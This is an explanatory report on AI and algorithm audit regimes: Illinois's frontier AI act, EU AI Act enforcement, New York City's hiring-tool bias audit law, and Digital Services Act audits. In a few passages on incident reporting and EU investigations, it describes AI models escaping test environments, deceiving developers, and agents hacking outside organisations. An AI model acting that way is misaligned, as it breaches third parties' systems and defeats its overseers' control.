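The Act also concentrates on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The Act leaves harms such as biased hiring software and bad medical advice to other laws.

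#### The annual audit

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit provisions start on January 1, 2028. From then on, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every year it must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the framework and with the Act's rules on publication and honest statements.

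The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tested. The rules do exclude more blatant conflicts. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking.

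The auditor's report must contain:

1. A statement of whether the developer has "substantially complied".
2. Any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement.
3. A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
4. The names of the people who took part in the audit.
5. Any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.
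6. The methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.
7. The lead auditor's signature.

This list is good because it lets a reader learn how the auditor reached the conclusion and who was responsible for it, which companies' announcements about outside testing often leave out. But the words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor a lot of discretion. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that the Act does not define "internal controls".

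#### Publication and redaction

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers much of the Act.

The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use and for five years afterward.

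The developer makes the redactions itself, and the Act doesn't appoint anyone to review them. If a developer removed an embarrassing passage by calling it a trade secret, the attorney general could argue that the published report didn't comply with the law, but would probably need the redacted passage to prove it.

#### Who may read the full report

DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Under the statute, officials can get the report "with redactions, upon request", which adds little to what anyone can find on the developer's website.

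Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, which implies that officials will sometimes have the full version. A developer could hand over a report voluntarily. The attorney general could also demand it as evidence during a lawsuit, and the Act preserves the state's powers under other laws. But officials would most need the full report earlier, when they were deciding whether to sue.

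An employee could tell the attorney general what the redacted passages contain. The Act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report to the state a violation or a specific and substantial danger. The section with this protection does not mention outside auditors, whom the developer may bind to confidentiality. The auditor who wrote a finding may therefore be less free to explain it to the attorney general than an employee who read it.

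One reason not to give the state the full report is that it might describe exactly how to steal a model, and hackers do break into government computers. The exemption from records requests would not stop them. But Illinois could have let a few officials read the report on the developer's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor. That would have let the state check the redactions while protecting the secrets, so the omission looks like a serious weakness.

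#### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework,
- fails to have the independent audit,
- fails to report a critical safety incident, or
- breaks its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same limits, but California doesn't raise its limit for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

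Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Because the Act leaves existing remedies in place, someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and cite the published audit as evidence.

The emergency management agency can impose one small penalty itself. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a yearly statement of its identity, owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The agency can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. It also publishes a list of the developers that have filed. From 2028, anyone can compare that list with the developers' websites to see which ones have failed to publish an audit.

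Skipping the audit might still save money in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, which is at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. Skipping it again is less attractive because the maximum penalty for a second violation is $3 million.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the rule has a gap, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and entered another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Several of the incidents that alarmed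 the public in 2026 were like this.

DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have released a discussion draft under which the US government would license the organisations that audit large developers. If a federal law has equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incidents, the Illinois agency can let developers comply with that law instead of the state's rules. Breaking the federal rules would then count as a violation in Illinois too.

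### Supervision and fines under the EU AI Act

EU authorities can demand far more information than Illinois officials can, and they can also remove a product from sale. They divide the work according to who built the system:

- **The AI Office** supervises general-purpose models. It also covers products whose provider built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.
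- **National market surveillance authorities** supervise most other AI systems.
- **The European Data Protection Supervisor** covers AI that EU institutions use.

The maximum fine depends on which rule is broken. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the limits for banned practices and unmarked AI output, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) gives those for general-purpose models. In each case, the higher figure applies to large companies.

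| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A banned practice, such as offering a tool that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Failing to mark AI-generated output | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the requirements for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

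#### National authorities and products

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects an AI system poses a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system and must tell the other member states.

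Suppose France banned a hiring tool and Germany objected that the ban was unjustified. The Commission would then consult both authorities and the company. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, every member state would have to take similar action if the Commission upheld the ban, and France would have to lift it if the Commission didn't. One national authority can therefore set off a ban across the whole EU market, a broader effect than any fine in Illinois could have.

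Authorities can also act on faults in the paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists a missing CE mark, an incorrect declaration of conformity, a failure to register and unavailable technical documentation. If the provider doesn't correct these faults in time, it can lose access to the market. They are much easier to prove than discrimination. If the provider assessed its own system, an authority may also first learn from these faults that the provider didn't do the assessment properly.

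For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to demand the provider's documentation and training data, and also the source code if other tests prove insufficient. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so for now the authorities mainly enforce the bans and the duties to tell people about AI.

Enforcement also depends on member states naming authorities and giving them enough resources, according to the Commission. When the transparency rules took effect in August, Denmark had not named a national supervisor or set up a route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The country had earlier appointed authorities for the banned practices, and those authorities carried out the inspections.

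#### The AI Office and developers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's safety practices and suggest improvements. If these fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can:

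1. request information,
2. request access to a model in order to test it,
3. require the developer to reduce a risk,
4. impose a fine, or
5. have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Office can fine a developer just for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In principle, the Office could demand the same audit report that an Illinois official has no explicit right to read.

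The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. They asked about copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

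In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

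The investigation may fail on a point of law. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption may cover the incidents. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents had reached real companies' computers. But the developers had intended the tests to stay inside a simulation, so this argument may not succeed. If the exemption applies, the Office will have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

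Staffing is another limit. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. By early December 2026, the Office had announced requests for information but no fines under these rules. The lack of fines is not surprising after four months, but nobody yet knows how large a real fine would be.

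### One finding in Illinois and the EU

Calder, a fictional developer with $4 billion in yearly revenue, sells its models in the United States and the EU. Its framework promises that outside specialists will test every new model's hacking ability before Calder's staff use it widely. In 2028, an auditor finds that Calder skipped this test for one of its six new models because the specialists were busy. Staff used the model for four months, and then Calder released it.

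#### In Illinois

The auditor first has to decide whether the omission is a material deviation. Five of the six models had the test, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year might call that substantial compliance and leave the sixth out of the report. The process would then end before any official heard of the problem.

Suppose the auditor does report it. Calder must publish the report within 30 days, but first removes the model's name, the kind of test and the length of the delay to protect its trade secrets and cybersecurity. The public version says that one evaluation "did not take place as scheduled". The attorney general's staff can't tell from this whether Calder missed a minor check or deployed an untested hacking tool on its own network. Unless an employee calls them, they may well move on to another case.

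If the attorney general sues anyway, Calder will probably have to produce the full report, which makes the violation easy to prove. The court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.025% of Calder's revenue.

Calder could book the specialists earlier next time, as the legislators wanted. It could instead change the promise in its framework so that the test happens only "where practicable". The Act allows this if Calder publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor might then find full compliance even though nothing at the company had improved.

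#### In the EU

The AI Office has no automatic right to a copy of an Illinois audit. It might read the redacted version online, or learn more from an employee or from a company that builds on Calder's model. If nobody alerts the office and its staff are busy with larger developers, it takes no action.

Otherwise the Office would probably start with a conversation. Calder might agree to run the missing test within a month, and the case would end there without a penalty. That is better for the public than a fine that leaves the test undone. But other developers might never hear about the case, and any that did would learn only that skipping a test leads to a conversation with the Office.

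If Calder refuses, the Office can request the full report and fine Calder for withholding it. Calder's lawyers will argue that the four months of internal use fall under the research exemption. Their case is much weaker for the period after the release, when the model was on the EU market and Calder had a duty to assess its risks.

The Office can then run its own tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model proves dangerous, the Office can require Calder to add better safeguards or withdraw it, and can impose a fine of up to $120 million. Calder can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the case could take years, and Calder may have replaced the model several times by then.

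## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to get an independent audit of certain hiring software every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others are breaking the law or aren't covered by it.

### What the law requires

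The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, then wrote detailed rules. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains both the law and the rules.

#### Which software counts

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs), which use machine learning or similar statistical methods to give job candidates or staff seeking promotion a score, a rank or some other simple result. A program that sorts résumés can be an AEDT even if it only helps to decide who gets an interview. Spam filters, spreadsheets and software that only transcribes interviews don't count.

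The result must also carry a lot of weight. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers an employer only if it does one of three things:

- It relies on the software's result alone.
- It gives the result more weight than any other single factor.
- It uses the result to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, such as a manager's judgement.

Suppose an employer grades every applicant on an interview and a software score. If the software score makes up 51% of the final mark, the software is an AEDT and needs an audit. If each makes up 50%, the employer can use the same software without an audit, because neither outweighs the other.

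#### The yearly audit

An employer may not use an AEDT if its last bias audit is more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor commissions the audit, and the auditor needs no licence. One person commenting on DCWP's draft rules objected that the city was regulating the companies that use AI but not the auditors, who might favour large clients (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*).

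The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women and Asian men. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability. The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning results from real applicants, and may pool data from several employers that use the same software. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data from another source, but the published summary must explain where the test data came from.

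#### Publication and notice

The employer must post a summary of the audit in a clear and conspicuous place on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the numbers of applicants, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also post the date it started using the software.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using an AEDT, and the notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told DCWP that this wait would delay urgent hiring. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. The final rules largely removed the problem by letting employers post a general notice on their websites in advance, but an applicant may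 never see that notice.

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* says the law gives applicants a right to request another method of assessment. Under the rules, however, the employer doesn't have to provide one, so an applicant who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

#### Penalties, and no pass mark

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day on which an employer uses an unaudited AEDT is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

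An employer doesn't violate Local Law 144 by getting a bad audit result. One example in DCWP's rules is an audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants get high scores at 58% of the rate for Hispanic applicants, and Asian women at a third of the rate for the most successful group. An employer could post these figures on its website and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a rejected applicant could sue under them.

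### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
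|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, the limit under the four-fifths rule. US enforcement agencies have generally treated a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact, though that doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. If the software had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, and the employer would have had reason to investigate.

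#### Software that gives scores

When software scores applicants without deciding who advances, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate.

The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to be selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's. The audit would not detect this disparity. Holistic AI, a firm that does these audits, warned DCWP before the rules became final that some patterns of scores could make the measure misleading.

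#### Small groups

One person can greatly change a small group's impact ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. If it advanced one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids false alarms, but an auditor may never calculate a ratio for Indigenous applicants, however low their selection rate is.

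#### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't tell employers their sex or race, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examined how much this could matter. It assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to one group, then calculated that group's lowest and highest possible selection rates.

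Suppose that 50 people of unknown sex also applied in the example above. If all of them were women, 150 women applied.

- **Lowest ratio:** None of the 50 advanced, so the women's selection rate is 40 out of 150, or 0.27. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives 0.53.
- **Highest ratio:** All of the 50 advanced, so the women's selection rate is 90 out of 150, or 0.6. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.2.

The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from severe discrimination against women to a clear advantage for them. (At the upper end, an auditor would make women the comparison group, and the men's ratio would be 0.83.)

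The 50 applicants of unknown sex were probably not all women. If they divide between the sexes in the same way as the known applicants, 25 of them were women, and the women's ratio would be between 0.64 and 1.04. Even this range is too wide to show whether the software meets the four-fifths rule.

### What students found on 391 employers' websites

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job advertisements as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, looking for an audit report and the notice to candidates.

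| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers had put the documents in a page footer or among their privacy policies. None of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

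The study undercounts notices because the students didn't submit applications and so couldn't see notices that employers send by email. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. But the researchers found only two more audits when they asked employers to correct any mistakes.

#### Null compliance

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know this. An employer without a visible audit might be in any of seven situations:

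1. It doesn't use an AEDT.
2. It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
3. It uses hiring software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has had an audit and is keeping the result private to limit its legal risk.
6. It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents where almost nobody will find them.

An outsider could not tell all of these employers apart, although the first is obeying the law and the second and fifth are breaking it. The third may be doing either, depending on how much weight its managers give the software's results.

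Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when the public can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. Such an employer may well be complying fully. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published audits, which could be every employer that needed one, if no others used an AEDT, or fewer than 5% of them, if all 391 did.

The main cause is the discretion the rules give employers. Two companies can buy identical software and rank their applicants in the same way, but only the one whose managers rely more heavily on the ranking needs an audit. Each employer makes this judgement itself, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software wasn't an AEDT.

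### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports from 31 organisations. These covered 116 audits, because some employers used several tools, or one tool for several kinds of job.

They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applications. The gap makes it doubtful that so few of these companies had an AEDT in New York, but it doesn't measure how many are breaking the law, since some tracking software only stores documents.

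#### Ratios below 0.8

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they seem, because a full audit under this law contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations). If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being that low, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely at the software, but it may result from small numbers.

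Missing data on race and sex is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, this information was missing for more than half of all applicants. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible values for each ratio. For 70% of the ratios, the lower end was below 0.8. Under a milder assumption about who the applicants with missing data were, the share fell to 28%.

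The 70% figure is close to a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that its assumption is unlikely to be true. It means that most of the reassuring ratios can't rule out discrimination, not that 70% of the comparisons involve hidden discrimination.

#### Data from elsewhere

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data was useless because the auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so with enough invented applicants, the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real software does.

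Historical data can also mislead if the auditor pools it across employers. Suppose that 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply to a group of employers that all use the same software, which advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. A bank then adds its own 200 men and 200 women. The bank sets a higher passing score, and the software advances 100 of the men but only 20 of the women. The bank's own ratio is 0.20, but the pooled ratio only falls from 0.90 to 0.89. The bank can lawfully publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

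They also found that several employers' audits had identical results for what seemed to be the same software. Pooling could explain this, but the reports didn't make it clear.

#### Careless reporting

Many reports did not follow the rules. The legally required date on which the employer began using the software was missing for 86% of the audits. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for software still in use. Some employers posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

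Some vendors and auditors claimed much more than their audits showed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in some audits that had no demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law makes this audit washing easier because it sets no pass mark, so auditors and vendors can invent their own.

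### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits government agencies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the two accounts agree on the main findings.

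#### Complaints that never arrived

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state's auditors tested how the city handled them. They called 311, the city's phone line for public services, and tried to report problems with hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. The city sent many of the callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer they were trying to report. The instructions on DCWP's website were also unclear.

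A few months before the report came out, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, and described an "education-first approach" to the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of good behaviour if most complaints get lost.

#### One problem or seventeen

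DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing bias audits, and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

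No tribunal has ruled on these potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DCWP had a workbook for investigating employers and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither when making these decisions.

The 32 companies were also the easiest to check, because they had published something. An employer that used an unaudited AEDT and posted nothing would not have been on the list.

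#### The city's reply

The Comptroller's office made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, clarify how people can complain, track complaints from start to finish and consult the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

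DCWP refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to pursue all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and argued there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The second argument is circular. Null compliance means evidence of widespread violations won't appear unless someone with legal powers looks for it, and DCWP was declining to look. The promised improvements will help applicants who already suspect a violation but will do little about employers that disclose nothing.

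### New management in 2026, and changes in Washington

Soon after the Comptroller's report, in January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office with a new DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

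Under Levine, the department has enforced other laws forcefully. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency that included more than $2.2 million in civil penalties. Those cases were about pay and illegal fees, and no case on the firm's list came under Local Law 144. In August, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to file a complaint but had no register of audits or list of penalties.

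The rules haven't changed since 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithms affect the city government's own employees, including in hiring, but it doesn't amend Local Law 144.

Federal policy may cause more trouble. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of the law against employment discrimination. The department argued that the guidelines had pushed employers towards racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces that law, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November.

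Local Law 144 can work without the four-fifths rule, since it has no pass mark. Its list of races and sexes is more vulnerable, because the city borrowed it from the categories that employers must use in a yearly report to the EEOC. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report. If it does, an employer could argue that no categories remain for a bias audit to cover. The city could prevent this dispute by copying the present list into its own law.

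### Why the record is so weak

The researchers and the state's auditors offer four explanations: the law's narrow scope, the department's limited resources, the lack of a central register and the legal risk of publishing.

The law's narrow scope is probably its biggest problem. An employer can avoid the audit by changing how much weight it says it gives the software. Regulators therefore can't identify violators by looking at employers' websites, which makes the law's other problems harder to solve. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition of an AEDT. A simpler definition would cover any software that scores or ranks candidates, whatever weight the employer gives the result. More employers would then have to pay for audits, including some whose managers barely look at the scores, but regulators could much more easily tell who was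 breaking the law.

Limited resources explain part of the weak enforcement. Mayuga testified that the department had received no new resources for the law and lacked expertise in AI and discrimination. These limits are a fair reason for not inspecting hundreds of companies, but they do little to excuse the department for finding only one problem where the state's auditors found 17. It already had the documents and could have asked the city's technology office for help.

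Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the department can enforce the law proactively, though it rarely does. The auditors' reading seems better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first.

A central register of audits would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from overwriting old results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, with a standard format and a permanent archive. But it would not reveal the employers that never file an audit. To find them, the city would have to require every employer above a certain size to file a short declaration stating what hiring software it uses and, if it has no audit, why it thinks the law doesn't apply. The city could punish a false declaration much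 more easily than it can punish an employer for disclosing nothing.

The legal risk of publishing an audit gives employers a motive not to post one, especially as the penalty for posting nothing starts at $500 or less. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though they couldn't establish why.

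This explanation has limits, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio below 0.8, so a low figure doesn't always stop an employer from publishing. The risk may also be changing, because federal officials have turned against claims based on unequal results. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will remain liable for such results even if the guidelines disappear, and experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advise employers to keep testing their hiring methods. An employer's lawyer could still reasonably advise against posting a bad audit.

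### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point out that without it, applicants and researchers would have had almost no public data on how these tools treat different groups. The audits are flawed, but they provided enough information for Gerchick and colleagues to identify the flaws, and the state's auditors used the same kind of documents to check the city's work. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of a city acting because there were no comprehensive national rules.

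The law's lack of a pass mark is also defensible. If the city had banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, it would have banned some because of the result for a single applicant in a small group. Vendors would also have had a strong reason to adjust their software or data until every ratio was just above 0.8. Publishing the figures lets other people debate what they mean. But this defence works only if the figures are reliable and people can find them.

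The law may have benefits that outsiders can't see. An employer that commissions an audit and doesn't publish it is breaking the law, but it still learns how its software treats women and minorities, and it may fix a problem without disclosing it. No one has measured how often this happens. Wright and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

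One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AEDTs for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. No law requires the company to publish an impact ratio for its recruiters. Another commenter on DCWP's draft rules objected that the usual alternative to an AEDT is a recruiter who glances at a résumé for ten seconds, sees the applicant's name and school, and keeps no record of the reasons for a rejection.

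## Audits of large online platforms in the EU and of forensic DNA software

New York City lets employers judge for themselves whether they need an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, avoids this problem because the European Commission publishes a list of the services that need one. Forensic laboratories must also validate DNA interpretation software before using it in criminal cases. In both fields, auditors have written long reports that can satisfy the rules without establishing whether a platform protects its users or which DNA samples the software can interpret reliably.

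### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com. The Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT's listing is separate from the AI Office's supervision of the model behind it.

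These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They also have narrower duties, such as telling users why a post was removed. Under Article 37, each company must hire and pay an independent auditor to check, at least once a year, whether it meets all these duties.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for these audits. The first audited period begins four months after the Commission adds a service to the list, and the report is due within a year after that period begins. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be ready around the end of 2027.

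The auditor has much better access than most outside evaluators of AI models. The company must give the auditor all necessary data, including personal data, and access to its algorithms, test environments, offices and staff. The company may not influence the auditor's methods.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or questions the company's benchmarks.
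- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach any of these conclusions with a high level of confidence must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so that opinion is a poor guide to how well a company meets its duties. If an audit covered 80 duties and a company had an independent 2% chance of failing each one, the company would have about an 80% chance of a negative opinion.

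Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also makes recommendations. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report", in which it describes how it will follow them or justifies not doing so. It must publish the audit report within three months, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. The public version may leave out confidential information, but the Commission receives the full report. Illinois's AI law does not explicitly give state officials the right to an unredacted report.

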